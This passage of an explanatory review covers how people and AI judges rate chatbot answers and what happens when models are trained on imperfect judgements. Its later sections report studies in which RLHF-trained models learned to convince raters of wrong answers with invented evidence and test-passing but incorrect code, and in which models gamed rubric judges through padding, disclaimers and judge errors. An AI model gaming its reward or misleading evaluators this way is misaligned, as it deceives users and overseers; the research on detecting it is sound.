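But raters often can't see whether an answer is accurate. In the earlier two-quality model, sound advice matters three times as much as warmth, but the rater notices only a fifth of it. Suppose answer A is one unit warmer and answer B is one unit sounder. When the answers are scored singly, A leads by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which gives it a 60% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. Now suppose that comparing the answers side by side doubles the effect of the difference in warmth, much as comparison magnified differences in the poetry-book study. If raters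 still notice only a fifth of the soundness, A's lead grows to 1.4 and its chance of winning to 80%. If the contrast also prompts them to check B's kidney warning and they find it true, they give soundness its full weight, and A's chance drops to 27% even with the effect of warmth doubled. Side-by-side presentation could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether it leads raters to notice the quality that is hard to judge.

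### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers scored each response on its own from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the responses in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers told both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their verdicts for the analysis. They then turned the scores into rankings by counting the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner.

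The two formats gave different results for 59% of the pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each combination.

| Result from single scores | Compared: equal | Compared: first better | Compared: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| First better | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Second better | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two times in three. Overall agreement was still poor, since the verdicts matched on 41% of pairs and two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions would match on 33%.

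Much of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the format, because different people did the two tasks, and people who did the same task also disagreed a lot. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one person's comparisons matched the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 63%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the table combines three people's verdicts on each side, which should remove some random error.

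A follow-up came closer to Hsee's design. Annotators saw two responses together but gave each its own score from 1 to 7, so only the presentation changed, not the scale. In 58% of 500 comparisons, these scores picked a different winner than the scores given to each response alone. Bansal and colleagues' explanation is that people focus on different attributes in each format. To show that presentation was responsible, they would also need to know how often two rounds of scoring responses alone would conflict, because a rate of 55%, for example, would mean that presentation hardly mattered.

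This mixed format is still in use. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells raters that they see two responses together only to keep their 1–5 scale calibrated. It also forbids them to use search engines, which makes sense for judging style but would leave factual errors hidden.

### Did people attend to different attributes?

The direct evidence for that explanation comes from written reasons that Bansal and colleagues collected for 50 instructions. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling and gave a long list of rules, including a 30-word limit. One response followed some of the rules, while the other, a longer story about two people and an orange, broke most of them. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the story, and one of them called the other response "kind of boring in comparison".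 People who scored the responses separately gave the story a 2 for breaking the rules and the other response a 4.

In this example, the livelier text fared better when raters compared the two, and the text that followed instructions more closely fared better when they scored each one alone. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people score denser responses higher but prefer accurate ones when they compare. Each pattern may hold for some pairs, and a handful of examples can't show which is typical.

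The explanation is plausible, but the paper's statistics don't settle it either. Preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words in the human comparisons, and longer responses didn't get higher single scores, so length had no visible influence in either format. Pairs whose winner differed between the formats had closer scores than pairs whose winner was the same (an average gap of 1.28 points against 1.58). A shift in attention could produce that pattern, but so could random error, which reverses close calls most easily.

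The reasons raters give may not be what drove their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons people gave for choosing between two answers. Factors close to the dataset's main criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, appeared in 90.1% of the reasons and style in 5.9%. But the guidelines had told these people to focus on substance, so they had reason to mention it whatever had swayed them. Measuring how much an attribute affects raters' choices requires varying it and seeing whether the choices change.

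Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on single scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. When people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the picks based on single scores won 39.2% of the time and those based on comparisons won 45.1%, against 33.9% for unselected responses. When people scored the answers singly, the picks based on single scores improved on unselected responses by 5.0 points and those based on comparisons by 4.3 points, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared.

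For human evaluators, comparison may have been the more sensitive test. GPT-3.5 showed a clearer crossover as an evaluator. In a version with a different type of reward model, it favoured the picks based on single scores when it scored singly (47.7% to 42.0%) and those based on comparisons when it compared (47.3% to 43.9%). Random error wouldn't normally produce this pattern, so the two formats seem to favour different things, at least for this AI judge.

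### Translators who marked errors both ways

The closest direct test on people comes from machine translation. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which professional translators marked every error in news translations, along with its type and severity. The same three translators judged each translation both alone and alongside a competing translation, which removes one of the problems with the Alpaca experiment.

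The translators were much more consistent when they saw translations side by side. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, the translators marked it identically 67% of the time, up from 24% when they saw the translations singly. For English–German, the figure rose from 40% to 78%. They also marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese–English translations. Part of this increase came from relabelling errors they had earlier marked as terminology or style. But a review of 50 passages from the system with the largest increase also found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked before. Song and colleagues suggest that comparison helps most when only one of the translations contains the error, since the difference between them then shows the rater where to look.

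English–German showed no similar increase. The translators also had another year of practice, because they made the single judgements in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024. That might explain why they became more consistent even across translations they had never seen together.

These translators could find accuracy errors because they had the original text and knew both languages. In the first two formats, they also had to mark each error. In a third format they only said which translation was better, and their agreement was barely higher than when they marked errors in one translation at a time (0.238 against 0.218 for Chinese–English and 0.240 against 0.235 for English–German, where 0 is chance). When they marked errors in two translations side by side, agreement reached 0.251 and 0.359. Raters who choose between chatbot answers usually do something closer to the third format, so much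 of the benefit of side-by-side comparison may depend on error marking that they don't do.

The study shows that comparison can help experts find errors when they are looking for them, but it doesn't show how much those errors would count in an overall impression, because a fixed formula converted the marked errors into a score.

*RankME* (2018) also found that people rated computer-generated text more consistently when they judged outputs relative to each other on a continuous scale.

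### AI judges and irrelevant features

Experimenters can have AI judges repeat a judgement thousands of times, changing one feature at a time. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did this with four open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. They told the judges to assess only whether a response followed its formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs. They then rewrote responses to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing whether the responses followed the instructions.

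When the original and the rewritten version both followed every instruction, the correct verdict was a tie. Judges that scored the two versions separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though the prompt allowed ties.

The researchers tested whether the scores were identical only because single scoring is insensitive to all differences. They paired a fully compliant response with one that broke one, two or three instructions. Raters identified the better response in both formats, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers then made the worse response more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, mainly when that response broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of single scoring hardly changed.

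A third test used open-ended conversations. The researchers recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, rewrote the other in one of the three styles, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared responses and 9% when it scored them one at a time. The rates were similar for all four judges and all three styles. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since a reader might find the new wording better, and even a neutral rewording would flip some close choices. The formatting tests are easier to interpret because a program could check which answer was right.

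In a related demonstration, rewriting answers from the three lowest-ranked models to sound more assertive moved those models sharply up a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on single scores changed less.

Comparison can help people give important attributes proper weight and still produce these results, because it magnifies any difference a judge can see, whether or not it matters. An assertive answer may be as acceptable as a plain one when seen alone. When the two appear together and follow the instructions equally well, tone is the main difference between them, and a judge reluctant to declare a tie will choose by tone. With the CD changers, comparison brought out a difference in sound quality, which the buyers wanted, but here it brought out a difference in a feature that the judges had instructions to ignore.

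The same magnification is useful when the visible difference is the one that matters. In *Before the Action* (2026), an AI judge assessed hypotheses from 15 models. Its comparisons separated the models clearly, whereas its scores on a 1–5 scale put them all within a point of each other. Scores that barely differ are little help in choosing a model, though a clearer ranking isn't necessarily more accurate.

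The 35% and 9% are not estimates for human raters. Tripathi and colleagues tested no people, and a language model may favour assertive text for reasons unrelated to how people perceive contrasts. The tests with a known right answer also covered only formatting, which a careful judge can check from the text. Single scoring would have no advantage for an accuracy error that the judge can't detect, because the judge would miss it in either format.

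### Scoring criteria together or one at a time

A judge with several criteria must also choose whether to apply them all in one pass or each in a separate pass. This choice matters for rubrics, where a single answer may be judged on a dozen criteria. The recent tests of this choice all concern AI judges.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria are in the list. Qwen3-32B judged answers from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, in both ways. About 89% of its verdicts stayed the same, but because most answers had many criteria, only 36% of answers kept all their verdicts. Repeating the test with different random seeds changed at most 2% of verdicts, so the shifts weren't just noise.

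The shifts grew as the list of criteria got longer. On science questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between judging criteria separately and judging them together rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts. In one example, a smaller model scored an answer 3 out of 5 on both comprehension and factual support when it judged them separately. When it judged them together, it scored the same answer 4 on comprehension and 2 on factual support.

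The researchers then trained judges to give the same verdicts when working through a whole list of criteria as they gave when judging each criterion alone. For one model, the share of science answers with fully matching verdicts rose from 22% to 59%. The training makes a judge more consistent, but single-criterion verdicts aren't always better. Before this training, the two larger Qwen models agreed slightly more with GPT-4.1 on medical answers when they judged criteria one at a time, while the smallest Qwen model and a small Llama model agreed with it more when they judged the criteria together. Related criteria may sometimes give a judge useful context.

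*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same choice against human preferences. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, spending an average of 12 minutes on each pair. Twelve AI judges then compared the same pairs, judging the criteria together or separately, and with or without writing a reason before each verdict. The table shows how each change affected the judges' average agreement with the annotators, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best judge scored 49.4 in the basic format.

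| Change | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|
| Separating the criteria, no reasons | −0.2 |
| Separating the criteria, with reasons | −3.0 |
| Adding reasons, criteria together | +1.4 |
| Adding reasons, criteria separate | −1.5 |

Without reasons, separating the criteria made almost no difference on average. When the criteria were together, the gain from adding reasons came largely from three weak judges, which gave more verdicts in a usable form. Six of the other nine got worse. When the criteria were separate, adding reasons reduced agreement most on truthfulness, by 4.6 points.

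One possible explanation is that a judge that has to write at length about a single criterion finds a difference to write about. Reasons were about twice as long when the criteria were separate. The human annotators saw no difference in truthfulness in 72.4% of the pairs, and the AI judges called ties far less often. But Mikhailov and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a human tie can mean either that both responses were true or that the annotator missed an error. The annotators could look facts up, but only one person labelled each pair before a second reviewed the work.

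A judge's reasons are also poor evidence that its verdict is right. In a follow-up, people read some of the reasons without seeing the responses and tried to work out which verdict each supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human annotators, readers matched its reasons to its own verdict 87% of the time and to the annotators' verdict 2%. Someone checking only that the reasons support the verdict would approve most of these verdicts.

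Human raters may show interference too. In the earlier mismatched-response test, crowdworkers rated off-topic text as less factual, as if its irrelevance had affected their judgement of its accuracy. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a report on systems that turn structured data into sentences, collected crowdworkers' ratings of quality and naturalness in separate tasks to reduce the correlation between the two. The workers who rated naturalness didn't see the source data, so errors in the content couldn't influence them.

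### A test of reference information for raters

None of these experiments repeats the CD changer study with AI text by telling human raters the normal range of an attribute and measuring whether they then give it more weight. The closest is *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), which found that crowdworkers were better at judging machine-written text when they saw human-written text alongside it. The paper attributes this to better calibration. But human-written text both shows raters what good writing looks like and gives them something to compare with the machine-written text, so either could explain the improvement.

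A direct test could use an attribute that raters can see but can't interpret. Each answer to a history question could come with the number of claims per 1,000 words that a fact-checker had failed to confirm. All raters would know that lower is better, and half would also learn that the figure usually runs from 1 to 12. The researchers would vary the figure and the warmth of the answer independently, and each rater would score a single answer from 0 to 100. If evaluability works here as it did for the CD changers, the figure should affect scores more among raters who know the range. Another group would see two answers side by side. Knowing the range should matter less for them, because the second figure already provides a reference point.

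Such a study would be affordable. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and learning the range widens the gap between good and bad figures from 5 points to 15. The study would need four groups to test one good figure and one bad one, each with and without the range, with each rater scoring only one figure. About 125 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change in the gap.

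Two more conditions would make the result easier to interpret. Some raters would learn the range but not see the figure for their answer. Their scores should track accuracy no better than before, since knowing what is normal doesn't reveal a hidden value. Others would see an irrelevant figure, such as average sentence length, with its range. If the range made raters give sentence length as much extra weight as they gave the unconfirmed claims, it would be drawing their attention to whatever number it accompanied, and adding a range to a rating form could make the scores worse.

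## Experiments that train models on imperfect judgements

In theory, a rater who misses most errors can still improve a model, so knowing what raters miss isn't enough to predict what training will do. Researchers test this by training a model on an imperfect signal and scoring its answers with a better one. In an early experiment, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that as training raised a reward model's score for a model's summaries, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall for learned reward models, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found it with rubrics. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps improving while the answers get worse, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of the recommender system.

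### Wrong answers that convince people

If training fooled only the reward model, a developer could spot the decline by reading a few answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can fool people too.

The experiments used two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several readers with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the unit tests for the problem, 34 on average. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

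For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers based this rule on a pilot study in which raters checked each program with two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and raters' verdicts (0.49).

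People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task. The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The 10 raters for programming were engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

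| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The researchers calculated the false positive rates using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

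Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading experiments and for nine of the ten programmers.

The trained reading model argued more consistently, whereas before training it had sometimes defended both answers in the same argument. It also backed wrong answers with quotations or invented evidence that raters found convincing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer of the errors that raters check for first. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which it often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The model's program from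 before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, although such programs typically failed the rater's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the model learned to choose better answers but not to explain them, so raters often said they were unsure. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing. A developer who compared these models by approval alone would have favoured the wrong ones.

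### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

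They then repaired the version with the Chatbot Arena reward by switching to a newer model, letting it reason before answering, and giving both it and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

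Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes would be more convincing than before. They also didn't repair the other two versions. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code. But they say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of their criticism, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

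Wen's team replied there that shortening inputs is common among developers with limited computing power. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

This defence is reasonable for the reward model, but less so for the model in training, which usually couldn't find the right answer and so could raise its score only by becoming more persuasive. The human results still show that training on a judge who can't assess accuracy can make errors harder for people to catch. They are weak evidence of how often this happens when the model could earn the same reward by being right. The programming result is closer to ordinary practice, because passing two easy tests is at least part of being correct.

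Some evidence suggests the same effect where no answer key exists. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%, and also increased misleading language. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" rose by about 10%, empty rhetoric by 6%, and unverified claims and true but misleading statements by about 4% each. The increases were larger on a benchmark called Marketplace.

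### Training against a rubric

Rubrics should make it harder for a model to succeed by sounding good, because each criterion names something definite. Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The reward in their experiments is

R = [Σ(w > 0) w × g + Σ(w < 0) |w| × (1 − g)] / Σ|w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the AI judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The first sum adds up the desired features that are present, and the second adds up the penalties that the answer avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

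Suppose the ibuprofen rubric gives 5 points for warning about the kidneys, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist, and −4 for saying the combination is always safe. An answer that warns about the kidneys, doesn't mention a pharmacist and doesn't claim the drugs are always safe scores (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75. It would score the same if it got the maximum dose of ibuprofen wrong.

This reward can fail in two ways. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be bad for a reason the rubric doesn't cover. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel scored answers with the same rubric as the training judge, so any disagreement between them pointed to judge error. The panel also compared answers without the rubric, and differences between these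 verdicts and its own rubric-based ones pointed to gaps in the rubric.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, one run used a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. In a test before training, the weaker judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% in each subject.

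### When the judge is wrong

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the newly credited progress was false. With the better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

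On HealthBench's doctor-written criteria, the model trained with the weaker judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316 and declined little from its peak.

The judges made similar kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the cheap judge made about seven times as many as the better one. In 36% of the false credits, the answer covered only some of the points that a criterion required. For example, a judge might accept a warning about the kidneys alone when the criterion also required one about blood pressure. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, or accepted a claim without the required explanation. In 29%, it accepted a statement that was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim required.

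Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but the share of false credits from the cheap judge rose by about 25 points for them too. Both are far smaller than leading commercial models, which may have more real knowledge to add before exploiting a judge becomes the easiest way to score higher. Commercial models may also be better at finding the judge's mistakes, so it is hard to predict from these runs how large the problem would be for them.

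The cheap judge's score kept rising to the end, so it gave no sign that the panel's score had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric's requirements without seeing them. The gap's trend matched the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and indicated a stopping point within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

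### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't deduct points for an error that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the better judge, panel models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their scores without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

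| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Even without the rubric, the judges' prompt included detailed instructions to score these qualities, pay special attention to factual correctness, and rate a long answer with several errors below a short answer with none. Someone who cared most about completeness might have preferred the trained model.

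The drop in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than less reliable claims. An answer scored 7 if it had no detectable errors, 5 if it had one or two, and 1 if it had five or more, regardless of length. Training nearly tripled the average length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, so the score could fall even if each claim was as reliable as before. Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations are consistent with this. As answers to the same question included more of what the rubric rewarded, the number of false claims tended to rise (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not (−0.01). Even if that share stayed the same, a patient reading the longer answers would come across more false claims.

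On HealthBench, the disagreement was milder. The trained model scored about 0.31 on criteria written by doctors, up from 0.21 for the original model, while its overall score without the criteria fell by only 0.24 points out of 7.

The panel may also have been wrong. When judging single criteria, each panel model agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human experts usually agree with each other. But the claim that training made the model worse is based on the panel's overall preferences between two answers, which that check did not cover.

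### Why presence is easier to list than absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics rewarded content without penalising mistakes enough. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria for including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something bad, such as false or invented statements, carried 8.6%.

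During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, and a model can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

A doctor can list the few facts a good answer about ibuprofen needs, but not every mistake a bad one might make. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer got full marks because the rubric checked only the capital's name. Adding a criterion about the continent would catch this error but not a wrong population or river. The paper's method uses one AI to look for bad answers that pass a rubric and another to repair the rubric. This raised the rubrics' accuracy at picking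 the better of two answers from 70% to 77%.

A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" would cover every error, but to apply it a judge has to know whether each statement is true, which rubrics were meant to make unnecessary. So even when experts write the criteria, most of the weight can end up on attributes that are easy to judge.

Adding up the points makes this worse because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, easy criteria can make up for a serious omission. Suppose the kidney warning is worth 5 points and six minor criteria about headings, tone and disclaimers are worth 1 each. An answer that meets all six but leaves out the warning scores 6/11, while an answer with only the warning scores 5/11. One alternative is to group criteria so that an answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

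### Testing the explanation

Mahmoud and colleagues showed that training on the rubric changed the model, but their evidence that the shortage of absence criteria caused the decline is only correlational. They suggested testing this by changing the weights. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did so in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same small model and rubrics from the same collection. They also tried adding two general criteria, one against padding and one against false claims.

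Their own method, FORK, changes the reward more fundamentally. It splits an answer into sentences and asks an AI judge whether each one is correct and necessary. Each criterion has one unit of credit to share equally among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point leaves less credit for each sentence. Those with too little credit count as unnecessary. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, recall is the weighted share of criteria met, and in the basic version

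reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that meets 90% of the criteria, but only 10% of whose sentences are useful, scores 0.9 under the ordinary rubric and 0.18 under this formula. GPT-5.4 scored the results on medical questions.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to original model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
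| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Giving absence criteria more weight barely helped, so the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues measured is probably not the whole explanation, though there may also have been too few of these criteria for extra weight to matter much. Penalizing every unnecessary or false sentence reversed the result, which is experimental evidence that the ordinary rubric did damage largely because a model could add text without penalty.

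The judge had the same instructions as Mahmoud's panel, which favour concise and accurate answers, so the test partly measured what FORK had trained for. With different instructions, the judge still preferred FORK's answers to the original model's 84.8% of the time. Ryu and colleagues also found that FORK left factual correctness close to the original model's level, so much of the gain over the ordinary rubric came from avoiding a decline. FORK can penalise a false sentence only if its judge recognises it as false. The training judge's verdicts on correctness correlated at 0.70 with the majority verdict of three leading models, which means many errors could still earn full reward.

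### Hiding part of the rubric

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to make the rubric less predictable. A model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted list can meet the criterion "well organised" on every question, whatever the list contains. In Rubric Dropout, training ignores a random selection of criteria at each step, usually 30% or 50% of them. All 16 answers to a question are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

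Shan and Shao describe the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to a single estimate of what matters, and dropout is a standard remedy for overfitting in neural networks. Randomly dropping rubric criteria doesn't change the average incentive, because every criterion is equally likely to be kept. It does make the reward noisier, especially when an answer's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. An answer that is a little better on many criteria gets a steadier reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

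They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on other questions and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the answers. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, every science answer reached the length limit, and many consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

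The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
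| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

For the largest model, dropping half the criteria recovered about 2 of the 3 points lost since the peak in medicine, and 7 of the 17 lost in science. The gains were largest on criteria that needed substance, such as comparing findings or taking the patient's circumstances into account. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical score slightly lower than with no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

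Most of these figures come from a single training run. When the team repeated the medical run with the 4-billion-parameter model and half the criteria dropped, the score fell from 26.2% to 23.1% and the gain over no dropout disappeared, which is a reason for caution about the other figures. The science results for the largest model are more convincing, because both dropout rates gave gains of more than 6 points and the advantage of the 50% rate lasted through further training.

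The team also tried dropping similar criteria together, since a near-duplicate can keep rewarding a shortcut after the original is dropped. They reported gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8 comes from the later pair of medical runs with the 4-billion-parameter model. In the earlier pair, the new method did slightly worse.

Dropout hardly changed the best score a model reached during training, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have done about as well without it. But finding the peak requires a better judge, and the one in this study cost at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Dropout is therefore useful mainly to a developer who can't tell when to stop. The stronger judge also scored answers against a rubric, so the recovered points show that the models met more of the listed criteria, but not whether their answers had fewer errors of kinds the rubric didn't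 cover.

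## Preference data, leaderboards and deployed systems

In the training experiments, researchers chose the models and judges. Evidence about the chatbots people use comes from records of users' choices and from what companies and outside testers report after a release. This evidence is more realistic, but nobody varied one attribute at a time, so we can rarely tell from it why people preferred one answer to another.

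### Estimating what people reward

The usual method is a regression that extends the Bradley-Terry model. Each AI model gets a strength, s, and each measured attribute of its answers gets a weight, β:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in formatting) + …

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they have the same role here as the score gap in the basic formula. Researchers can add terms for agreement with the user or for accuracy if someone has labelled the answers for those properties.

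Regressions on preference data often omit accuracy, because labelling it means checking every answer, and the omission distorts the other weights. Suppose people give length a weight of 0.2 and accuracy a weight of 1, and answers that are one unit longer are on average 0.3 units more accurate. A regression without accuracy will give length a weight of about 0.5, more than double its true value. Even when accuracy is included, a small weight for it is ambiguous, as in Hosking and colleagues' regression, because people may have missed the errors or not minded them.

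### Adjusting a leaderboard for length

Leaderboards built from users' votes can use the same regression to estimate how models would rank if their answers were equally long. In this invented example, users compare models X and Y in 1,000 contests.

| Contests | Number | Won by X | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's answer is twice as long | 800 | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| Both answers are the same length | 200 | 48% | −0.08 |
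| All | 1,000 | 59.6% | 0.39 |

On a common leaderboard scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, X's overall record puts it 68 points ahead of Y. In the regression, longer answers account for 0.51 + 0.08 = 0.59 of log-odds, leaving −0.08 for X itself. This puts X 14 points behind Y on the adjusted leaderboard.

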